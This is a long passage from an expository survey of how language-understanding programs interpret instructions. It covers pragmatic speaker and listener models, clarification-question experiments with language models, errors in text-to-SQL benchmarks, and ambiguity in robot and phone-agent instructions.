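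The result depends on the speaker choosing her words this way. If she picks any true word at random, "blue" is equally likely for both objects, and the literal listener's even split is correct. The pragmatic listener with α = 3 still chooses the cube with 82% confidence but is right only half the time. If she always says "blue" instead of "pyramid", the pyramid becomes twice as likely as the cube, and the pragmatic listener is wrong more often than right.

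This listener models the speaker, because it represents which object she may have in mind and how she would try to communicate it. But it uses the same model for every speaker, so in practice it works much like a built-in convention.

### Teaching SHRDLURN to remove red blocks

*Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) applied these equations to a game named SHRDLURN, after Winograd's program. The player sees stacks of coloured blocks and the arrangement she has to reach. The program is given only the current stacks and starts with no vocabulary. She types a command in whatever language she likes, and the program lists the results of the actions she might have meant, with the most likely first. She scrolls to the one she wants and selects it, which moves the blocks and gives the program an example to learn from.

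The program learns weights for pairings of words with parts of logical forms. This causes trouble early in the game. Once "remove red" has turned out to mean removing the red blocks, the word "remove" alone counts in favour of that action. When the player types "remove cyan", the program puts removing the red blocks first. Psychologists have found that small children avoid this mistake, because they tend to take a new word as the name of something new. The pragmatic listener avoids it too, as Wang and colleagues show with made-up probabilities:

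| Interpretation of "remove cyan" | Remove red | Remove cyan | Another action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pragmatic listener | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

A speaker who wanted the red blocks gone would more likely have typed "remove red" again, since that had worked. The program still cannot determine what "cyan" means, but it stops offering the red blocks first.

Wang and colleagues paid 100 people three dollars each to play through 50 puzzles, and collected 10,223 commands. They had each version of the program learn from each player's commands in order, and measured how often it would have put the right result first. They ranked the players by how little scrolling each had needed.

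| Program | 10 best players | 50 best players | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises whole commands | 25.4% | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Literal listener | 48.6% | 44.9% | 33.3% |
| Pragmatic listener | 52.8% | 45.8% | 33.8% |

The speaker model added 4.2 points for the ten best players but, judging from the averages, only about 0.1 points for the other ninety. Of those ninety, 22 typed random words or single letters and finished the game by scrolling. Others were trying but changed their wording. If a player types "remove" in one command and "discard" in the next, the pragmatic listener takes the new word as a sign that she wants something different. The speaker model did not help these players, and sometimes it made the program worse.

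Breaking commands into words and logical forms into parts improved accuracy far more than modelling the speaker did. Breaking them down raised accuracy by 23 points for the ten best players.

The players also did a good deal of modelling, adapting their commands to the program. "Remove the red ones" became "Remove red" as the game went on. One player used "the" in each of the first 20 commands and never in the last 75. Another started with both "remove" and "discard" and settled on "remove". Five players invented their own languages, which were more precise than ordinary English. Users of the old database interfaces had also needed to learn what the program could handle, but those interfaces often returned only a refusal. SHRDLURN immediately listed results for every command, so players could see what had worked.

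### Routes that a writer would have described differently

Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, returned to the virtual hallways where MARCO had followed directions. They trained one set of neural networks to turn directions into routes, and another to turn routes into directions. The first set, the base listener, proposes 40 routes for the directions it receives. The second set, the base speaker, estimates how likely each route is to have produced those words. For directions *d*, the program chooses the route *r* with the best combined score,

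$$\arg\max_{r}\; P_{\text{speaker}}(d\mid r)^{\lambda}\times P_{\text{listener}}(r\mid d)^{1-\lambda}$$

where λ sets how much the speaker's estimate counts.

In one example, the directions are to walk along the blue carpet "and you pass two objects". The base listener walks to the far end, passing two objects as directed, and stops at a sofa. The combined program stops earlier, because someone describing the longer route would more likely have written "go to the sofa".

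Fried and colleagues also tested the method on three sets of puzzles: mixing coloured liquids in beakers, moving people around a scene, and rearranging shapes called tangrams. Each puzzle has five instructions in a row.

| Task | Base listener | With base speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Hallways, single sentences | 59.6% | 64.4% |
| Hallways, complete routes | 13.5% | 24.5% |
| Beakers | 69.7% | 72.0% |
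| Scenes | 70.9% | 72.7% |
| Tangrams | 69.6% | 69.6% |

The gain is largest on complete routes, where one early mistake can cause errors in all the steps that follow. A comparison of 20 base listeners with a mix of 10 listeners and 10 speakers tested whether the extra networks alone could explain the improvement. The mixed group still did better, though by only 0.8 points on the scenes.

An earlier parser from Yoav Artzi and colleagues, which had no speaker model but started with dictionary entries supplied by hand, had completed 35.4% of the routes. Knowing more about words and hallways therefore raised the completion rate more than reasoning about the writer did. The base speaker had learned how people in general describe routes and, like MARCO, treated all six writers alike.

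### When the speaker makes the effort

The same networks can write directions. The base speaker proposes several descriptions of a route, and the base listener checks which of them would lead to the right place. When Fried and colleagues asked people to follow the resulting directions, this check raised their success rate from 29.3% to 75.3% on the beakers and from 60% to 88% on the tangrams, where people following human instructions succeeded 66% of the time. Across the four kinds of task, modelling the listener added between 12 and 46 percentage points, compared with at most 11 from modelling the speaker.

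Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, found a similar imbalance in a game without words. One person, the designer, knows which of several identical-looking keys opens which door, and places the keys on trays around a room. Another person, the user, sees only the room and has to work out what each key opens. The researchers compared people's choices with two kinds of mathematical model. In the literal models, the designer puts each key wherever it saves the most walking, and the user assumes that a key opens a nearby door. In the pragmatic models, each also considers how the other will reason.

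For people placing keys, the literal model's predictions correlated with their choices at 0.32, against 0.95 for the pragmatic model. For people interpreting the room, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.95. These figures measure how well each model matches human judgement, not how often anyone opened the right door. They suggest that when a person arranges things with the user in mind, a simple interpreter has little left to work out. The exceptions were rooms where a key lay equally far from two doors. The literal model rated both doors equally likely, but people reasoned that a helpful designer would have put the key for the first door somewhere less confusing, so this one had to open the second.

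### One red key or two

In the experiments described so far, the pragmatic listener tried to work out what a description referred to. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a listener that infers the speaker's reason for wanting the object. In the main test, a person wants one of four gems, which often lie behind locked doors, and a robot helps by fetching keys or opening doors. Each key opens only doors of its own colour. The robot watches the person take some steps and then receives an instruction such as "Can you pass me the red key?"

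Their program, CLIPS, works out for each gem how the person and the robot could best reach it together. It estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to take the steps it saw, and uses a language model to estimate how likely she would be to say those words. In simplified form, for a gem *g*, the steps *a* and the words *u*,

$$P(g\mid a,u)\propto P(g)\,P(a\mid g)\,P(u\mid g)$$

Suppose the person wants either the yellow gem or the blue one, and both are equally likely at first. She steps left, which has a probability of 0.6 if she wants yellow and 0.3 if she wants blue. She then asks for the red key, which has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05 respectively. (These numbers are invented.) Multiplying gives 0.12 for yellow and 0.015 for blue, so yellow is now 89% likely. Her step alone would have made it 67% likely, and her words alone 80%.

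CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the gems the person might want, so it can often help before it knows which gem she is after. In one case, she asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two, and it unlocks the one that leads to both the blue gem and the green one. In another, she asks for a single red key, but two red doors stand between her and her gem, so the robot brings two keys.

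Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with a literal robot that followed the wording of an instruction with the least effort. They also tested versions of CLIPS that used only the person's words or only their actions, and asked 100 people what the robot should do.

| Helper | Share of its help that was right | Share of the right help it gave | Length of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 97% | 97% | 1.00 |
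| CLIPS, words only | 90% | 83% | 1.26 |
| Literal robot | 65% | 54% | 1.55 |
| CLIPS, steps only | 43% | 40% | 1.68 |
| People | 83% | 85% | not measured |

CLIPS did much better than the literal robot even without the person's movements, because it inferred what goal would lead someone to say those words. In 25 household problems, such as bringing the right number of forks after someone has put out three plates, 64% of the literal robot's help was right, compared with 87% of CLIPS's. The version of CLIPS that used only words got 59%, so the movements mattered more in these problems. A fixed rule to bring as many forks as plates would also solve the fork problem.

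These are the clearest results in favour of modelling the speaker, but the conditions suited CLIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the problems to include unclear instructions, and the simulated person followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. The program also checked each possible goal, which the researchers acknowledge would not work with many more goals. The railway clerk had the same limitation. None of the robots could ask a question, so the experiment does not compare CLIPS with a literal robot that asks "Which red key?"

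Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, later gave the same sort of puzzle to language models. They adapted the gem game into 20 scenarios, eight with clear instructions, six with incomplete ones and six with ambiguous ones. They gave three models a description of the game, a few extra rules, and either two worked problems or seven worked examples of the reasoning. One rule was to infer which gem the person wanted. The table shows how often each model identified the right gem.

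| Helper | Two worked problems | Seven worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| 52 people | 80% | not tested |

With 20 scenarios, each answer is worth five percentage points, so the two better models were about level with people once they had seen seven examples. The models could therefore infer goals in this game, but they needed more guidance than people, who had only the two worked problems. All three models have since been superseded. The experiment included no literal interpreter, so it does not show how much inferring goals improved the robot's help. Its measures also gave no credit for asking questions.

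### Three directors with different views

When no participant has complete information, an instruction can be wrong as well as unclear. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, tested language models on a building task of this kind. Three "directors" each see one side of a structure made of large Lego blocks and tell a "builder", who sees none of these views, what to do. Language models play all four roles.

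The researchers told the builder to take each message at face value, told it to consider how well each message met Grice's maxims, or gave it no advice on interpretation. In some games the builder could also use a tool that estimated how far each director's instruction would advance the structure. The builder was always GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows how much of the structure the group completed in 20 turns, beyond what was there at the start. Each figure is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points either way.

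| Advice to the builder | GPT-4.1-mini directors, tool | GPT-4.1-mini directors, no tool | GPT-5.4-mini directors, tool | GPT-5.4-mini directors, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Face value | 6.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Grice's maxims | 8.7 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |

Advice to reason about the directors' messages gave a borderline improvement over no advice in one of the four columns, when GPT-4.1-mini directed and the builder had the tool. It made no clear difference with the newer directors. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini already wrote instructions that a literal builder could follow, which would fit the results on good speakers above. The face-value builder was still a language model that had learned how people talk, so it was much less literal than SHRDLU.

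The tool helped more consistently. The researchers regard it as a way to reason pragmatically, but an estimate of progress towards the finished structure is useful to a builder whether or not the builder reasons about the directors. A single builder who could see all three views and a list of legal moves completed more than 60 percentage points, so most of the difficulty lay in communicating the information.

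Reasoning about the speaker could make up for some faults in the instructions but not others. The outcome hardly changed when a director gave two instructions in one turn, but moves failed more often when a director described the blocks inaccurately or kept asking for changes to a side that was already finished. A builder that correctly works out what such a director wants is still working from a false description, so it would do better to check with somebody else. A human builder did this in a recording of the same task. When one director described a block only as long, the builder asked about its colour, and a different director answered.

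### Pia, Lisa and the price of a question

In the block-building game that Bila and colleagues devised, the partners Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa each give 20 instructions, eight of them complete. The usual assumption correctly fills the gaps in all 12 of Pia's incomplete instructions, but in only four of Lisa's. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5.

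A builder that made no other mistakes would get the following scores:

| Policy | Pia | Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Ask about every missing detail | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Guess with Pia, ask Lisa | 200 | 140 | 340 |
| Guess until a partner's detail breaks the pattern, then always ask that partner | 200 | at least 125 | at least 325 |

Asking about everything scores higher than guessing about everything, even without a model of the speaker. Adapting to the partner scores up to 60 points higher still. The policy in the last row achieves most of that further gain by remembering only whether the usual assumption has ever failed with each partner.

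None of the three models that Bila and colleagues tested played this way. The last column gives the average score, calculated from their other figures.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

GPT 5.1 almost never asked questions, even when Lisa's instructions had repeatedly misled it. Gemini asked both partners about nearly every missing detail. It got more structures right than GPT 5.1 but scored lower because its many questions reduced its score. Since it had asked for almost all the missing information, most of its remaining errors must have come from building badly, which reasoning about Pia or Lisa would not fix. The figures appear to come from only four sessions per model, so small differences between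 the models mean little, but the failure to treat the two partners differently is much clearer.

The models could tell the partners apart to some extent. In a separate experiment with 30 sessions per model, they could not ask questions but rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. On complete instructions, the average was above 3.85 with both partners. On incomplete ones, GPT 5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's 0.28 lower and Claude's 0.1 lower. GPT 5.1's confidence thus depended most on the partner, yet it asked almost no questions when it could. Gemini remained wary after it switched from Lisa to Pia, and kept guessing at details that Pia's context would have settled. At the end, the models' comments described Lisa as leaving out more than Pia, although both left out details equally often.

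People adjusted their questions more sensibly. In an earlier study with the same instructions, half of the participants asked at least one question, although they received no answers. Participants who asked questions did so for 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's.

How often a program should ask depends on the cost of a question and the cost of a mistake. If a correct action is worth *R*, a wrong one costs *L* and a question costs *c*, a program whose guess has a probability *p* of being right should ask when

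$$p<1-\frac{c}{R+L}$$

assuming that the answer always leads to the correct action. In the block game this gives 1 − 5/20, or 75%. If a wrong structure cost 100 points, as dropping a pallet might, the program should ask unless it was more than 95% sure. If questions were free, it should ask whenever it had any doubt. When Bila and colleagues tried free questions in a pilot, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. A model of the speaker is therefore most useful when questions are expensive and mistakes are cheap. It also has to estimate its own reliability well. The listener that was 82% sure of the blue cube would guess under the block game's rules, and with a speaker who chose her words at random it would average 0 points instead of the 5 it could get by asking.

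The formula also depends on the program detecting when there is something to ask about. That is easy in the block game, where an instruction to stack two blocks lacks a colour. But "Can you pass me the red key?" is unambiguous when only one red key is in sight, even if the speaker will also need a yellow key for the next door. A literal robot would hand over the red key and wait. A robot that first asked "Which gem do you want?" could plan the whole route from the answer. It would then have a model of what the speaker wants because she had told it.

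## Language models as translators of commands, 2017–2026

CLIPS used a language model only to estimate how likely a speaker was to say certain words. More often, engineers have the model translate the whole English request into a database query, a temporal-logic formula or a robot program. Most such systems have no grammar like the one Winograd wrote by hand or the one Zettlemoyer and Collins's program learned. They still translate into a formal language, because databases and motors need exact instructions.

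### Translation without a grammar

The first neural parsers borrowed their design from machine translation. An encoder network turns the words of a sentence *x* into lists of numbers, and a decoder network uses these to write the logical form *z* one token at a time. (A token is a word, a symbol or a piece of a word.) Each token's probability depends on the sentence and on the tokens already written, and the probability of the whole logical form is their product:

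$$p(z\mid x)=\prod_t p(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1},x)$$

No part of the network corresponds to a dictionary entry for "borders" or a rule for noun phrases. The network can therefore produce an output for any sentence, including the loosely worded ones that gave categorial grammars trouble. But the output may not be a well-formed query, and a word may not contribute the same meaning in a new sentence as it did in the training sentences.

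Early networks learned from thousands of sentences paired with queries. A large language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, including a lot of SQL, so it often needs only the question and a description of the tables. This removes much of the installation work that made English interfaces expensive in the 1980s.

The same is true when language models translate commands into temporal logic or robot code. If a nurse types "Go to the pharmacy. Go to Ward 3", a language model may well produce the formula that requires the visits in that order. Designers once had to add the convention that places are visited in the order they are mentioned, whereas a language model learns it from text, and no one can look up whether it has done so.

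### Old words in new combinations

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks reuse words reliably in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their dataset, SCAN, pairs about 20,000 commands with sequences of moves. For example, "walk left twice" becomes "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". A network trained on a random 80% of the commands translated more than 99% of the rest correctly.

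Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on other verbs in every kind of phrase, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". A person who had learned this much could carry out "jump twice". The networks got at best about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. When commands required more moves than any in training, they got at most about 21% right.

COGS, a benchmark that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, tested whether networks could translate ordinary sentences into logical forms. The training sentences might include "A hedgehog ate the cake" but never use "hedgehog" as the object of a verb, and the test would include "The baby liked the hedgehog". Networks scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training and 16–35% on the new combinations.

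In these coverage failures, the networks had learned both the word and the construction but could not combine them. SHRDLU could hardly have failed this way, because once Winograd had defined "cube", the word worked wherever his grammar allowed a noun.

Later work solved most of the problem on these tests. In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised one standard network's score on COGS from 35% to 81%, mainly by changing its setup and training. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a large language model 14 worked examples and had it break each SCAN command into shorter ones before translating it. The model got at least 99% right, even on the long commands. It may have seen parts of SCAN in training, since the test had been public for four years. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that such networks cannot combine familiar words in new ways.

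### Hospitals near the library

Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialSQL*, trace the request "Find all hospitals within 2 km of Brooklyn Public Library" through a system of this type:

1. The system links the words to the database. Hospitals are entries in a table of facilities, and the library is an entry in a table of landmarks.
2. It sets out the parts of the request as a logical form, with hospitals as the thing to find, the library as the fixed point, and "within a distance of 2 km" as the relation between them.
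3. The language model writes the query, which looks like this when slightly simplified and given clearer names:

```
SELECT hospital.name
FROM facilities AS hospital, landmarks AS library
WHERE hospital.type = 'hospital'
AND library.name = 'Brooklyn Public Library'
AND ST_DWithin(hospital.geom, library.geom, 2000)
```

4. The database runs the query. If something goes wrong, the system uses the feedback to revise the query and tries again.

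The last line of the query keeps only facilities whose position is within 2,000 metres of the library's.

A system can also restrict what the model writes in step 3, a method called constrained decoding. PICARD, which Torsten Scholak and colleagues described in 2021, checks the most probable next tokens and rejects any that cannot continue a valid query. Suppose the model has written `SELECT hospital.` and gives the column `name` a probability of 0.5, `title` 0.3 and `geom` 0.2. If the table of facilities has no `title` column, PICARD rejects that option, and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives `name` 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and `geom` about 0.29. In 1983, NLMenu used a grammar in much the same way to limit a person's choices rather than a model's.

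Running the query catches other mistakes. *Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of a system writing queries for Oracle's database software as if for MySQL, which uses a different version of SQL. It ends one query with `LIMIT 10`, which Oracle does not accept, and the database returns an error code. In another, it tries to join three names with a function that takes only two. These are coverage failures, and the model can use the error message when it tries again.

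Some systems avoid the problem by having the model write something simpler than SQL. *CoeusBI*, by Lian, Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, describes a service in which a language model produces an intermediate form that an ordinary compiler turns into the right kind of SQL. Thousands of people use the service every day. MASQUE had separated the meaning of a question from the customer's database in a similar way in the 1980s.

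None of these checks detects a valid query that means the wrong thing. One question in a widely used test asks for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf north of Qatar. A human expert wrote the query given as the correct answer, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) points out that it has the two numbers in the wrong order. The query runs without an error and looks up the weather in northern Ukraine.

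### Scores from Spider to Spider 2.0

Researchers measure progress in translating English to SQL mainly with three collections of questions. Tao Yu and colleagues published one of them, Spider, in 2018, with about 10,000 questions on 200 databases. The test databases do not appear in training, so a program cannot just learn one subject's vocabulary, as it could with GeoQuery.

BIRD followed in 2023 with larger and messier databases. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes its 12,751 questions from more than 37 fields, many of which come with a written hint. One hint explains that only the owner of an account qualifies for a loan. In March 2023, ChatGPT scored 39.3% with the hints and 26.8% without them. Much of the task is therefore knowing a bank's rules or a school's abbreviations, which a designer in the 1980s would have typed into the system's dictionary.

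Spider 2.0 imitates work inside companies, where a database may have over 1,000 columns and a solution may exceed 100 lines. In the original experiments (Lei et al., *Spider 2.0*, 2025), a program built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on the first Spider. Progress since then has been fast. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page has a leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions.

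| Collection | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | 12.4% (2018) | 91.2% (2025) |
| BIRD | 39.3% (March 2023) | 82% (August 2026) |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 13.0% (GPT-4o with a basic agent) | 90.3% (May 2026) |

The first Spider figure counts queries that match the reference query in form. The others mostly compare results after running the queries.

The leading BIRD systems add several stages around a model, such as choosing relevant columns, repairing errors and voting among candidate queries. *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* (The Decoder, June 2026) reported Google's own figures of 80.04% for the new Gemini-SQL2, about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

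A group of data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on BIRD. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, report that their model passed this score in August 2026, when it wrote 16 queries for each question and chose one from the largest group that gave the same result. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 reached the mid-80s. But the models answered a corrected set of questions, while the human score comes from the original benchmark, so the comparison does not show that the model is better than people. Spider 2.0's leaderboard has no human score.

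### When the reference answer is wrong

Jin and Zhu used a program to examine the reference answers in two of these collections: Mini-Dev, a selection of BIRD questions, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that had public reference queries. They then checked the program's reports by hand. An example can have more than one fault.

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev (498 examples) | Spider 2.0-Snow (121 examples) |
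|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the wording | 77 | 37 |
| The query misuses the tables or data | 152 | 44 |
| The specialist knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |
| At least one of these | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |

Other audits find fewer errors than Jin and Zhu, whose broad definition includes any question with more than one reasonable interpretation and any unclear output format. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes corrections to 412 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's development set, about 27%. An earlier audit of Mini-Dev found errors in 32.3%. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports 245 wrong reference answers in the original Spider's development set, 183 of them on questions that the GBV-SQL program had supposedly failed. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) audits three benchmarks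 and attributes over two thirds of apparent failures to flawed reference answers.

The errors affect which program looks best. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and reran 16 programs. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. SFT CodeS-15B dropped from 56% to 52%. On two of the questions newly marked wrong, it had counted duplicates, the same mistake the human annotators made.

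A program that learns from faulty examples can learn the annotators' mistakes as if they were conventions. Zhu and colleagues found that 52.1% of the reference queries they checked in BIRD's training set were wrong. For seven of the Spider 2.0 questions that Jin and Zhu examined, a program could give the correct answer only by removing quotation marks from the results, a step the questions did not mention. Spider 2.0's maintainers updated the reference queries in October 2025, after this audit, so the 90.3% score may have been measured against better ones.

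The audits also make the human score on BIRD harder to interpret, because it measures how often people's results matched the reference answers. If the hidden test questions have an error rate similar to Mini-Dev's, people could have reached 93% only if the errors often left the results unchanged or if people made the same mistakes.

### What still goes wrong

Unfamiliar words rarely stop a language model, which can connect "crimson" with a column of reds. The remaining coverage failures mostly concern the meaning of columns and values in a particular database. In a California schools database, a column called `rtype` distinguishes schools from school districts, but its description marked it as not useful. In a motor-racing database, the status "+1 Lap" means that a driver finished one lap behind the winner, but annotators had treated such drivers as not finishing. SHRDLU would have reported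 an unknown word, whereas a query based on these misreadings runs and returns a plausible but wrong list.

About 15% of the questions Jin and Zhu examined in each collection were ambiguous. One asks who had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, without specifying whether it means one year's race or all of them, or whether to return the driver's name or number. *SALUS* (2026) describes another BIRD question that is worded as if it had a single answer, although several human superheroes are 185 cm tall. A benchmark with one reference answer rewards programs for guessing the annotator's choice. *BIRD-INTERACT* is meant to correct this with 600 tasks in which the program can question a simulated user. It also includes commands that change the data, where a wrong guess does more harm.

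Alrashed and colleagues look for mismatches between the question and the query after the query is written. In one of their methods, a second language model, with no access to the first one's work, translates the query back into English, and the system compares the translation with the original question. TQA did something similar in White Plains but relied on the planner to read the result. In another of their methods, the system makes up a small database and checks whether the query returns what the question seems to require. Together, such checks caught 64% of a leading program's errors. At that rate, a program that got 180 of 1,000 questions wrong would still give users about 65 wrong answers.

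Researchers in this field often write that a query fails to capture the user's "intent", but they usually mean that it misstates the question. Queries that state the question correctly but don't serve the user's purpose are harder to find, because nobody in these tests needs the answer. The query for hospitals near the library measures distance in a straight line. It would still match the reference answer if the user planned to walk and faced a much longer trip, or had a broken wrist and needed an emergency department that was open.

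### Vials, volume and telephones

Researchers began using language models to plan robots' actions around 2022. In SayCan, from Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google, a language model estimated how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step. The robot multiplied this by an estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed from where it was standing, and chose the skill with the highest product. It could respond to a remark about a spilled drink by fetching a sponge, although nobody had mentioned one. On 101 tasks in a mock kitchen it chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. In *Code as Policies*, published the same year, Jacky Liang and colleagues had a language model write short programs that called the robot's functions for finding and moving objects.

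Both methods assume that the instruction is clear enough to act on. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a program can detect when it isn't. In the paper's opening example, a surgeon asks a robot to pass "the vial" from a tray that holds a harmless herbal extract and a lethal anaesthetic. The dataset contains 22,081 instructions for 703 scanned rooms, and 11,601 of the instructions are ambiguous. Nearly half of the ambiguous ones fit several objects of the same kind. Others use a vague adjective ("the large chair"), depend on where someone is standing ("to the left of") or name an unclear action ("deal with the cup"). Three people judged each instruction, and the dataset includes only those on which all three agreed.

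Existing models that work with 3D scenes struggled to tell clear instructions from ambiguous ones, even though the test excluded borderline cases. The test treats ambiguity as a property of the words and the room, so a robot can detect it without modelling the speaker and then ask for clarification. Information about the speaker would still resolve some cases. If the robot can see which way she is facing, "left" may be clear without any knowledge of her beliefs or goals. To choose between two vials without asking, it would need to know which stage of the operation she had reached.

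*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and phone-operating programs on 249 requests from 28 people in China aged 59 to 84, who had been asked what they would like a program to do on their phones. The best completed 49.8% of the tasks. This figure combines two kinds of scoring, the stricter of which required the program's steps to match routes that people had recorded. The best program completed 76.2% of the tasks in live applications.

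Many of the requests were less clear and direct than the commands in earlier phone tests. For example, "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it" does not specify an action. Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 requests as short, direct commands and ran two programs on both versions. The table shows how many tasks each program completed with each version.

| Kind of request | Share of all requests | Requests tested | AutoGLM | Qwen3-VL-Flash |
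|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 17.7% | 18 | 5 → 9 | 3 → 7 |
| Hesitant or self-corrected | 12.0% | 12 | 5 → 7 | 0 → 5 |
| Indirect | 19.3% | 19 | 6 → 12 | 5 → 9 |
| Unclear reference ("this number") | 12.9% | 13 | 5 → 10 | 5 → 7 |
| Missing details | 38.2% | 38 | 16 → 23 | 10 → 18 |
| All | 100% | 100 | 37 → 61 | 23 → 46 |

Wording clearly matters, since the tasks and phones were the same both times. But indirectness may not have been the main difficulty, because requests that were already clear improved by 22 percentage points for both programs, about as much as the average. The rewriting may have helped partly by putting every request into the style these programs had trained on. The rewriters also had to decide what each request meant, so they did part of the programs' work.

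Zhan and colleagues examined 63 of AutoGLM's failures and attributed 36 to misjudging either what the user wanted or what the phone could do. Sometimes the program treated an indirect request as a question and gave information instead of acting. A built-in rule could handle a complaint that the sound is hard to hear, because almost anyone who says this to a phone wants it louder. The test used single instructions, so it does not show how many failures AutoGLM could have avoided by asking the user a question.

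### Is the translator still literal?

SHRDLU's programmer could list everything the program stored about its user, but nobody can do this for a language model. The training text is full of people who want things, misunderstand one another and explain themselves, and representing what a writer is trying to do can help a model predict such text. Jacob Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that language models can infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author and use them to predict what comes next.

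In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues found that they could read estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class from the internal activity of an open chat model. When they altered these estimates, the model's answers changed. Education affects what a user is likely to know, so these estimates come close to a model of the speaker. The study does not show that a system uses anything similar when it translates a question about hospitals into SQL.

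These translators could also be following convention in much of what they do. In the block-building game, GPT 5.1 filled the gaps in Lisa's instructions as readily as those in Pia's.

We can test whether a program is following convention or modelling the speaker by changing what it learns about her while keeping the request the same. Suppose someone types "I'm deciding where to open shops. What is the largest state?" The parsers of 2005 had learned to answer by land area and would return Alaska. A language model can use the first sentence to choose population instead, and if it does, it is using the speaker's goal. An engineer could prevent this by passing on only the second sentence. The model might still guess at a purpose from the wording, but with much less evidence.

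AI companies claim that training can make models more literal. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) says that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and literally than earlier models, which inferred the user's intent more freely. It advises developers whose model does something unexpected to add a sentence stating what they want. Anthropic's 2025 guidance for its Claude 4 models similarly tells developers who want the model to do more than the request requires to say so explicitly.

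Anthropic's guidance also gives an example of an indirect request, like "Can you pass the salt?" If a programmer types "Can you suggest some changes?", Claude may only suggest them, even if the programmer wanted it to make them. Anthropic offers developers a choice of two standard instructions for the model. One is to make changes by default and infer the most useful action when the user's intent is unclear. The other is to give information and advice unless the user has clearly asked for changes. Developers can therefore partly control how literally the model takes requests, using instructions in plain English.

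Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presents literalness as good in itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Prompting Guide* (2025) warns that contradictory instructions can do more harm with a model that follows instructions precisely, because it spends effort trying to reconcile the contradictions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, a user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, and one who asks for help with an essay's flow probably does not want its argument changed.

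These documents are advice from the companies that sell the models. They include little measurement of how literal the models have become, and they describe only behaviour. A model that responds to "Can you suggest some changes?" with a list may have no representation of what the programmer wants. A model that represents both possibilities, suggesting changes and making them, could produce the same list by following an instruction to choose the cautious one.

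## The proposal for AI that does not model people, and how far the record bears on it

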